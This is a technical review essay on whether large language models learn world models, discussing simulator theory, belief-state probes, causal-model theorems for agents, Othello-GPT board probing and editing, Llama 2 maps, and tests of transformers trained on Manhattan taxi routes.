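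A model can also handle detours and still fail the condition. Suppose a table lists every sequence of up to ten moves from A, with the square where each one ends. All its entries are correct, and there are over a million for ten-move sequences alone. But "right, down" and "down, right" both end at E and have separate entries, so the table has no single code for a robot at E, and no f exists. The table also doesn't cover an eleventh move. Li and colleagues give a similar example for tic-tac-toe, and find it unhelpful to say that such a table has a model of the game. A table that lists the result of each move from each square would meet the condition with only 36 entries.

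Text rarely reveals the full state of the world, so a language model's code would usually have to hold a belief state, the probabilities an ideal observer would give to each possible state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proves that a network's internal vectors are belief states about the text to come if each vector is enough to predict the next token and, together with that token, the next vector. The proof works backwards from the last token. The vector just before it only has to predict that token, because no other text remains. The vector one step earlier is enough to predict the next token and then the next vector, which is already known to be enough for the rest.

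Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. A transformer can use all the earlier text for each prediction, so no single vector has to represent the whole situation.

### The simulator and its characters

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) turned Janus's distinction into advice on how to talk about chatbots. The simulator is the base model, the procedure that samples from it and the interface around it. It has no beliefs or goals, but the characters it produces, which they call simulacra, can appear to have both. The simulator keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than choosing one at the start, and the range narrows as the conversation goes on.

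Their main example is the game of 20 questions. Suppose a person picks a cat, a dog or a car with equal probability, then answers "Is it alive?" The answer is yes two times in three. A model that has picked nothing can also answer yes two times in three and, after a yes, later name the cat or the dog with equal probability, so its transcripts have exactly the same statistics as the person's. But if the user asks for the last answer again, the person always names the same animal, while the model sometimes names the other one.

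Such a model fully supports the sampling claim, even though it contains no chosen object, which a real game depends on. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could fix this by writing its choice in a hidden monologue. Reasoning models can do this in their chains of thought, provided they can still access their earlier thoughts.

The distinction also affects how to interpret a model's errors. A model trained before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as champions, as a well-informed person would have in 2018. A good simulator of letter writers should get the Earth's shape wrong when continuing a letter from someone who believes the Earth is flat. False statements therefore don't show that a model lacks an accurate representation of the world, and a tester has to consider which character the prompt calls for.

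Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network explicitly represents its characters. They use "role play" to describe behaviour, so the term does not directly support the claims about states or change.

### What post-training changes

Janus's description fits a base model best, because post-training moves a model's probabilities away from those of ordinary text. In the terms of "Simulators", post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, far more likely than all the others.

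After that, the model's probabilities no longer show how often things happen. For example, a base model continuing a story about a fair coin might write heads and tails equally often. If the people rating its stories preferred those with heads, post-training could make it write heads nearly every time. The model would be a worse simulator of coins, even if it still represented the coin as fair.

Post-training most directly weakens the sampling claim. Representations of states and their changes may well survive, because post-training starts from the base model's weights. Post-training could also improve rollouts, since reinforcement learning can reward a long chain of steps for reaching the right result.

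It also makes "running the model forward" ambiguous. Someone may ask the assistant what would happen, which gets a character's opinion, or may have the model play the environment and return the result of each action. These methods can give different answers, so anyone measuring how accurately a language model simulates something has to specify which one they used.

Role play may also describe systems less well as they gain abilities. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) warns against taking talk of a simple chatbot's beliefs too seriously, but accepts that enhancing the chatbot makes such talk more legitimate and, to a degree, talk of its goals as well.

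### The dispute over the phrase

Janus wanted a word that wouldn't imply that the network has its characters' goals, and "simulator" works well for that. The drawback is that the word makes people think of flight simulators, which engineers check against real aircraft. Nobody has checked a base model against most of what it writes about.

Sutskever speaks of the world for a different reason. In remarks quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, he calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that a network trained on it learns a compressed, usable representation of people and their circumstances. Mitchell contrasts this view with that of the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who attributes the success of language models to "approximate retrieval" from a vast store of memorised text. If Kambhampati is right, a language model should fail on unusual actions, as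 the patrol counter does.

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Marcus compares language models with classical software such as video games. A video game keeps an explicit record of its characters, their locations and their belongings. Marcus argues that language models lack such a record, and that this is risky. Engineers trust the game more because they can inspect its record. But the formal condition doesn't require a readable record, so a network could meet it with an encoding spread over thousands of neurons.

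LeCun's objections are the most detailed, and they don't apply equally to video and text. He wrote about Sora that modelling the world for action by generating pixels is "wasteful and doomed to failure", according to The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end*. He argues in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that most details of a future video frame are impossible to predict, and that nobody can compute a useful probability distribution over all possible frames. He wants models to predict abstract descriptions that omit those details, as the gas laws predict pressure without following any molecule. LeCun now runs a company, AMI Labs, and says he devotes all his efforts to such systems.

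He grants that the problem is much smaller for text, because a model can give a probability to every word in a finite vocabulary. His case against language models is that a world model must take a state and an imagined action and predict the next state, so that a planner can search for actions that lead to a goal. He argues that a pure language model does no such search. That is a good reason not to call it a planner, but a system can predict the results of actions correctly without choosing the actions itself. The rest of his definition is nearly the same as the change claim, and so is Brockman's phrase, "a real conception of how the world operates". The two men disagree about whether language models meet that standard, and tests with unusual actions can help settle the question.

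## Does good prediction require a model of the world?

The usual argument that language models model the world has three premises:

- Text reflects the world. "Dogs are mammals" appears more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals.
- A language model models text.
- Modelling is transitive, so whatever models text also models what the text reflects.

The transitivity premise needs support because it fails for poor models of text. A table of letter frequencies models English text, and English text reflects facts about dogs, but the table contains nothing about dogs. It captures some of the regularities in text but not those that come from facts about dogs.

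The argument that large language models are world simulators depends on the claim that, above some level of accuracy, a network can't predict text without representing the states of the world behind it. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) quotes Sutskever making this claim in a 2023 podcast. He said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

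### Tracking a hidden state

The best theoretical argument that good prediction requires a model of the world comes from hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and produces a symbol at each move. An observer sees only the symbols. One simple example produces 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden state is its place in the cycle, called "zero next", "one next" or "random next".

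An observer who arrives at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. These three probabilities are the observer's belief state. To update it after a symbol, multiply each state's probability by the chance that the machine would print that symbol from there, move the result to the state that follows, and divide by the total. Suppose the first symbol is 1:

- From "one next", the machine prints 1 for certain and moves to "random next", which gets 1/3 × 1 = 1/3.
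- From "random next", it prints 1 half the time and moves to "zero next", which gets 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.
- From "zero next", it can't print 1, so "one next" gets nothing.

The total is 1/2. Dividing by it gives "random next" a probability of 2/3 and "zero next" a probability of 1/3.

| Symbols seen | Zero next | One next | Random next | Probability that 0 comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
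| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After "1, 0" and after "0, 1", the best prediction for the next symbol is the same. But if that symbol is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A predictor that treated the two histories alike would predict the next symbol just as well but do worse on the one after it. Training on the next token alone can therefore reward a network for keeping information about later tokens.

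A general theorem proved by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield in 2001 implies that a network that carries everything forward in a single internal state can reach the lowest loss only if that state distinguishes all pasts that lead to different futures. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a transformer, because a transformer can also access the earlier text.

Shai and colleagues therefore tested transformers by training a small one on a process with three hidden states. Each belief state for this process is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The possible belief states form a fractal. A linear probe found the same fractal in the network's activations, including on inputs not used to fit the probe. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern disappeared.

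In another process, the machine prints two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the network's representations matched the distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-bit predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions it didn't need to predict the next bit. These were spread across layers, so the probe worked only on all the layers together.

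These processes had at most five hidden states, and the experiments didn't test whether the networks used the belief states to make predictions. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that perfectly predicts the process with 36 belief states without representing those states linearly. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't require a network to store beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read, even though training produced that form here.

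### From toy processes to real text

The number of possible states grows very quickly in a world with many parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) merged the outputs of five hidden processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The network trained on this stream used about 11. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which links the beliefs about the five processes, so tracking them separately loses some accuracy. The networks still tracked the processes separately at first, and moved away from this later in training if the noise was high. What a network represents therefore depends on the biases of training as well as on what the best prediction requires.

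Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers can't check a language model's belief states in the same way. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that behave like a mixture of three or more extremes. A group passed if the position between its extremes predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of 13 candidate groups passed on at least one type of sample, and none of the three random control groups did.

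For one of the five groups, pushing the activations towards an extreme also changed the model's text to match. The score was 0.42, but a control group scored 0.36, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. All five groups seem to concern grammar or style, such as whether a passage is in the first or third person. If these are belief states, they are beliefs about the kind of text the model is reading, which falls short of a model of what the text describes.

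### Agents that cope with change

Another line of theory starts from what a system can do rather than from its loss. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that makes good decisions after a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model describes what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value.

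The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether a machine is broken, and the machine breaks on 20% of days. The agent then learns that a saboteur will break the machine with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The chance that it is broken becomes q + (1 − q) × 0.2, which reaches one half at q = 0.375. An agent that always guesses well will switch its guess from "working" to "broken" at that value of q, so an observer can calculate the 20% from where the switch happens. Repeating this while forcing other variables to chosen values reveals what causes what.

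The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- The agent is told what has changed, and copes with every mixture of a large class of changes to any of the environment's variables.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent's decision doesn't itself affect the environment, as when a doctor only makes a diagnosis.

It also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack weak causal links.

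Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents whose actions do change the environment. The agent sees the full state of a finite world with fixed rules, in which it can get from any state to any other. It receives goals made of up to n steps, and its chance of achieving each one is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine the probability p of every transition (the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state) with an error of at most

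√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof again gives the agent a choice between two ways to succeed. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with probability 0.3. The agent can start with action a, and the door must then open at most k times in 100 presses, or it can start with action b, and the door must then open more than k times. A good agent starts with b when k is small and with a when k is large. It switches near k = 30, so its choices show that the probability is about 0.3.

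That goal has 201 steps, so for a perfect agent the formula allows an error of about 0.046. For an event with a probability of 0.001, it allows an error of 0.003, three times the probability. An agent could treat such an event as impossible and still be this good at its goals.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only the next step. To reach a particular room in one move, an agent needs to know which door is most likely to lead there, but not how likely. If every door is equally likely to lead there, every choice is equally good, whether the chance is 1% or 99%. Richens and colleagues use such a case to prove that the choices of a perfect one-step agent do not narrow down the transition probabilities at all.

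The one-step result is about choosing actions, so it neither supports nor undermines the claim that good predictors need world models. A language model has to do more than pick an option, because its loss depends on the probability it gives each token. To predict logs of button presses with the lowest possible loss, it would have to output the 0.3.

Both theorems apply most naturally to agents built on language models, and the relevant evidence is success on many varied goals. The theorems also prove less than the paper titles suggest. Someone could reconstruct a world model from the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses one to plan. In an experiment with a 20-state world, they recovered the transition probabilities well even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But those agents already had a learned model built in, so the experiment tested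 the recovery method, not whether agents without a built-in model develop one.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that act randomly or see only part of the world's state. The result holds even if all states look the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent no longer needs to know the underlying world. This matters for a language model because everything it observes, including feedback on its work, may reach it as text.

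### Different worlds, same observations

Very different worlds can produce identical observations. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, gives an example that works well with lamps. One lamp is switched on or off at random, and every other lamp copies one of the others. All the lamps are therefore always on together or off together, however they are wired. With three lamps there are nine possible wirings, including these:

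| Wiring | What an observer sees | What happens if someone forces B off |
|---|---|---|
| A controls B, B controls C | all on or all off | B and C are off, A is unaffected |
| A controls C, C controls B | all on or all off | only B is off |
| B controls A, A controls C | all on or all off | all are off |

A model trained on records of the lamps can predict them as well as any predictor could and still contain no information about the wiring. Describing the wiring of 100 lamps takes about 658 bits, and the records provide none of them. In a larger construction by Emadi, with 201 variables, about 10,000 bits are missing. No amount of passive observation reveals any of them, but 100 well-chosen experiments reveal them all.

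The lamps are an extreme case of a general result. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes three levels of causal questions: what we observe, what happens if we intervene, and what would have happened if things had been different. Answers at a higher level determine those at lower levels, but Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the reverse is false for almost all causal models. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with decisions over time, in which two environments produce the same records but respond differently to the same action.

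The lamps always match, so observing them reveals nothing about the wiring. The missing information can be much smaller in other systems. Emadi also considers systems in which independent noise affects each variable and every combination of values sometimes occurs. If the learner also knows which variables directly affect which, the number of bits that observation leaves undetermined is fixed, however large the system is. Text often supplies that knowledge, because people write about what causes what.

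### Reports of experiments

A language model only reads its training data, but much of that data records what happened when people intervened in the world. It includes laboratory results, repair manuals and complaints that a program crashed after an update. If an electrician writes "I unplugged B and C went out", a model can't reliably predict the end of that sentence without correctly predicting the effect of unplugging B.

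This is a good reply where such reports exist, but it doesn't help with untested systems. The reports are also a biased sample, because people are more likely to write up an experiment that worked. Richens and Everitt make the related point about their theorem that training on many tasks rewards a system for learning a causal model, but the system can't learn one that its training data doesn't determine.

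Another reply is that a difference between worlds may not matter if it never shows up in text. A mirror image of our world in which people also swapped the words "left" and "right" would have libraries that matched ours letter for letter, so no model could learn from text which of the two worlds it was in. The difference would not matter for any task whose input and output are both text. It would matter for a robot with a camera, although a single labelled picture could show which world the robot was in.

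The reply is weaker when two worlds have produced the same text so far but could produce different text later. If no one has ever unplugged a lamp from a set, the written record may not show how the lamps are wired. Once someone unplugs one, the wiring matters to anyone who asked the model for advice. A person who had read the same records wouldn't know the wiring either, but they could unplug a lamp to find out, and so could a model with the right tools.

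Some hidden facts are much better determined. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two predictors that agree about everything observable but explain it with different hidden variables. Suppose two newspapers report a football match, and either report alone reveals the score. Suppose also that each predictor's hidden variables fully explain why the reports resemble each other, so that the reports vary independently given those variables. Two independent reports could not always contain the same score unless the variables already fixed it, so both predictors' hidden variables must contain the score. If good predictors contain hidden variables of this kind, the theorem gives a reason to expect them to share facts that many texts repeat. This reasoning does not apply to a fact that appears only once.

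A model may also fail to learn structure that text rarely uses, because lacking it barely raises the loss, as with the fact that matters on one token in a million. The best counterargument is that general rules cover rare cases without the model having to learn them separately. For example, the row-and-column model of the patrolling robot handles detours that were not in its training data. But the patrol counter is simpler, so a bias towards simple solutions could favour the wrong model when detours are rare enough.

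### Meaning and form

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the link between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate with it. Text is only the form, so a system that has seen only text has no access to what the speaker intends.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people on separate islands. The octopus has never seen anything above the water, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other person faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has nothing useful to send. Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that the argument treats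 the octopus as an analogue of a large language model.

The story includes a prediction that a system trained only on form would reveal its shallow understanding when a question went beyond familiar patterns. Today's language models easily answer the question about the bear. The octopus had listened to only two people, whereas a language model is trained on text from millions, some of whom wrote about bears and about weapons. The models' success shows that text carries far more information about the world than the story suggests, but it doesn't show how they would do on something that nobody has written about.

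*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that under this definition, a system with access only to form can't have understanding. The system's success therefore can't refute the definition. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) responds to the same account by distinguishing several meanings of "understanding". If it means structural knowledge of how things relate, text is enough. If it includes the ability to act in the world, a system also needs motor skills and has to connect them to words.

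*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) treats part of the dispute mathematically. It studies a learner that never runs a program but sees assertions in the code, such as a line stating that two expressions are equal. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can use the assertions to work out which expressions mean the same thing. If an expression's value can depend on its context, then for some languages no algorithm can do this. Natural language depends heavily on context, but the result covers the worst case and requires exact answers, so it doesn't rule out a model that interprets most ordinary sentences correctly.

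*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* offers an empirical reply, arguing that representations learned separately from text, images, sound and brain signals share a common structure, so text must carry some of the grounding that the octopus supposedly lacks. The earlier nearest-neighbour comparisons found a real but modest overlap between text and image models.

The definition of meaning matters less than it seems to for the claims about states and change. A network could represent a chess position and update it correctly after every legal move without any link to physical pieces. It would have a model of chess by the criteria for those claims, whether or not it understood the word "bishop" in Bender and Koller's sense.

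### At the lowest possible loss, and just above it

A model that reached the floor exactly would assign the same probabilities as the source after every text the source can produce. It would have to respond differently to any two histories that lead to different futures, as the belief-state argument requires.

Two such models would also have closely related representations at the last step before the output. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that if two models give identical probabilities, the vectors from which they compute those probabilities differ only by a linear transformation, as long as the vectors use all the available dimensions. The result doesn't cover earlier layers, which could still differ.

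The guarantee holds only when the match is exact. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose probabilities are arbitrarily close in KL divergence, the measure that defines the gap, even though no linear transformation relates their representations. Both models become nearly certain of the same answer for each input, but they arrange the possible answers differently in representation space. The researchers found a similar mismatch between real image classifiers that performed about equally well. The construction means that we can't infer a particular representation from a small gap alone. Language models are often uncertain about the next token, though, so it doesn't show how common such mismatches are among them.

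A small gap does limit how much the model's text can differ from real text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers any test that reads a passage and judges whether the next k tokens are real or come from the model. The test's advantage is how much more often it answers "real" for real text than for the model's text. Averaged over positions in the text, the advantage is at most √(k × gap / 2), with the gap in nats per token. The 2024 estimate of Chinchilla's gap is 0.16 nats per token.

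| Tokens examined (k) | Largest advantage with a gap of 0.16 | Largest advantage with a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 100 | no guarantee | 0.71 |

An advantage of 1 means the test is always right. With Chinchilla's gap, the guarantee rules this out for only about a dozen tokens. With a gap one-sixteenth the size, it does so for about 200, which is still far shorter than a long simulation. Because the guarantee applies only on average, a model can satisfy it while failing badly in situations that text rarely describes.

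Even exactly optimal prediction of a source doesn't determine what a model does with text that the source never produces. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the analysis of an ideal learner makes no prediction about sequences held out of training, so the paper's predictions for them had to be based on the transformer's architecture. The patrol counter is exactly optimal if no log contains a detour, even though it fails on any detour.

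## Testing trained networks for a consistent world

The patrol counter and the row-and-column model can both have a low loss, so to distinguish them researchers have to look inside a network or test it in situations that its training data didn't cover. They can read a state from the network's activations, change that state and see whether the predictions change to match, or check whether the network's behaviour fits a single underlying world. Most of this work uses small networks trained on one domain, such as a board game or a street map, because researchers know the true state at every step.

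### Reading the board from Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly give the current colour of each disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer GPT-style network called Othello-GPT on such lists, with one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They didn't give it the rules or the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. On new games, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the first version and 5.17% for the second, compared with 93% for an untrained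 network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game with a particular opening move from the training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations. A nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. The same kind of probe on an untrained network was wrong on about 26%, which is better than the 47% from always guessing "empty". A probe can recover part of the board from an untrained network because the activations still carry information about the input, so the evidence for learning is the difference between 26% and 1.7%.

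Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network stored the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been trained to read the wrong variable. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so a linear probe, which adds up the activations with fixed weights, can't identify the colour correctly on both. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy.

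The result extends to other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello games, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples. But this training was specific to the experiment, so the result doesn't show what the models represent after ordinary training.

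### Maps and dates in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed Meta's Llama 2 family of general language models for real locations and dates. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model, recorded the activations at the last token of each name, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from them. They did the same with the names of historical figures to predict the year each died. The scores below are R² on names the probe had not seen, where R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the probe's predictions explain.

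| Llama 2 model | Places worldwide | Places in New York City | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.219 | 0.785 |
| 13 billion | 0.896 | 0.237 | 0.804 |
| 70 billion | 0.911 | 0.359 | 0.835 |

Larger models did better on all three, but even the largest has only a poor map of New York.

A probe could score well worldwide even if the model has no map and records only which country each place is in. The probe could learn where each country is from its training examples and put every place near its country's centre. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this possibility and tested it by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a target's true location than it put the target itself. For the 70-billion-parameter model, this error rose from 7% to 16%, where random predictions would give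 50%. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model represents position.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) compared Llama 2 with static word vectors. A static word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which words tend to occur near a given word, and it is the same in every sentence. The simplest version averages the vectors of the words in each place name. A second version uses one vector for each Wikipedia article, so it can distinguish places that share a name.

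| What the probe reads | R² for latitude | R² for longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia article vectors | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

Much of the information the Llama probe recovers is therefore available from word associations, without running the name through a network. Most of the score comes from knowing which country a place is in. Guessing the average position of each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96, higher than the Llama 2 probe's. Within countries, the correlation between the Llama probe's predicted latitudes and the true ones was only 0.35.

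But Llama 2's activations contain more information about a place than its country. When Barenholtz removed everything in them that identified the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlation within countries rose to 0.55. Llama 2's median error is also less than a third of the article vectors', even though each article vector belongs to one specific place, while a name can be ambiguous.

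*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows mathematically how such maps can arise from the statistics of language, and finds them in both word vectors and large language models. Maps learned this way are still maps, but these results undermine the inference that a network with a readable map models the world more deeply than word associations do.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to correct for what the input already reveals:

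share recovered = (probe's R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is what simple features of the input can predict, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. For example, a place whose name ends in "-grad" is probably in eastern Europe, so spelling alone roughly predicts its location. Garg re-examined four well-known studies of language models, including one on geography and one on Othello, against a floor computed from the input text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

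A probe's R² can also fall without the representation getting worse, because a change in the test data can lower the ceiling, the highest R² possible. In one of Garg's experiments with small transformers, such a change lowered a probe's R² from 0.64 to 0.40. The new data contained less information about the target, so the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of the ceiling that the probe reached rose slightly, from 78% to 82%.

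None of these corrections shows that the model uses the information a probe extracts. The activations for a city's name might carry its latitude along with everything else about the city, without any later layer using the latitude. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that where training text is plentiful, models whose dates are easier to read with a linear probe tend to be better at tasks such as date arithmetic. We would expect this if models use the dates, but a better model could also have more readable dates and do better on these tasks for other reasons. Researchers have to change a variable in the activations to find out whether the model uses it.

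### Changing the board

Li and colleagues changed single squares in Othello-GPT's internal board by adjusting the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe detected a different disc on the chosen square. Editing one layer wasn't enough, because later layers recompute the board from the list of moves. In one example, the next layer restored the original disc. The researchers therefore repeated the edit in each of the last five layers.

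If the network uses its internal board, its predictions should now match the legal moves on the edited board. Before the edit, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors on that board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out. Afterwards they averaged 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned the moves for those boards from examples, because no training game contained them.

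Using the linear description, Nanda and colleagues made the same change by adding a fixed vector to the activations, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc, with 0.02 errors. These results meet the standard for the states claim, at least for Othello, because a simple probe can read the board from the activations, and changing the board state it reads changes the network's predictions to match.

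But a successful edit doesn't show that the network always relies on the board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have a shortcut that doesn't need every disc. Edits still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and a shortcut at once.

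The evidence from editing is much thinner for general language models. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model whose activation tracks dates. They gave the model prompts that ended where the decade of a famous song, film or book would come next, and fixed the neuron at different values. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. This shows that the neuron affects predictions about dates, but not that the model has a consistent timeline. A test comparable to the Othello edit would move a city to another country and check whether the model's answers about its climate, language and neighbours all changed to match.

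### One board or many local rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on LessWrong in 2024, gives the rival account of Othello-GPT. It accepts that a probe can read the board, but argues that the network computes the board with many separate rules, each for a small part of it.

Under one such rule, when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, but wrong if the disc on B4 or C4 was already "mine", and later layers then have to correct it. The group also looked for neurons that detect the patterns of discs that make a move legal. In three of the middle layers, neurons that each promote a single move detected 75% of Othello's 1,036 such patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

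The group's evidence is incomplete. It doesn't rule out that the network also has a compact general method. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle layers typically changed the probability of its move by only about 1.5 percentage points. The group also notes that a network with 25 million parameters has far more room for special cases than the game requires.

Readers of the post made a more basic objection, that an ordinary program for checking legal moves also carries out a long series of local checks, which would look like a bag of rules if they all ran at the same time. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so the network can't update the board one move at a time as a person would. A collection of parallel rules may be how such a network has to implement a board model.

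The two accounts therefore differ more over how the network computes a board than over whether it has one. The change claim depends mainly on whether the rules give the right board after every legal move. A complete set of local rules would do so, just as the 36-entry table does for the robot's grid, but a set with gaps would fail on some rare boards. The group suggests that such gaps may explain the 0.01% of predictions that are illegal.

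Networks trained on board games can learn more than local rules. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine at the time. They found that it represents the best moves for future turns and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on these representations. But Leela receives the board as input and learned to play well, so the finding doesn't show that a network can recover a hidden state from a list of moves.

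*MetaOthello* (2026) points out that researchers who study the insides of networks now use "world model" for any representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state. Probes and edits can show that such a representation exists, but they don't test whether the network's predictions stay consistent across all the ways of reaching a state.

### The New York taxi test

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces behavioural tests that need only a network's outputs. Counting legal predictions is not enough to show that a network has a consistent model of the world. In the paper's example, players drop discs into seven columns with 1,000 rows each. A program that chooses columns at random, with no information about the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions because columns are almost never full.

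Their tests instead compare pairs of histories:

- **Compression:** if two histories reach the same state, the network should allow the same continuations after both. A pair fails if the test finds any continuation that the network allows after one history but not the other.
- **Distinction:** if two histories reach different states, some continuations will be legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these that the network gets right, and precision is the share of the differences in its predictions that are real.

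A network allows a continuation, in this sense, if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%.

For their main experiment, they trained transformers on routes between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan. Each route lists the starting corner, the destination and then directions such as north or east. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random wandering.

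| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe finds the current corner | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3% | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained networks look excellent by the usual measures. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips. But when two routes reached the same corner with the same destination, it usually allowed different continuations after each.

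Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct a street map from each network's routes. Their method used only real streets unless a route couldn't be drawn with them. For the network trained on random routes, the map included flyovers across other streets and streets that ran in physically impossible directions. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network made them. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

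As a practical test, the researchers introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
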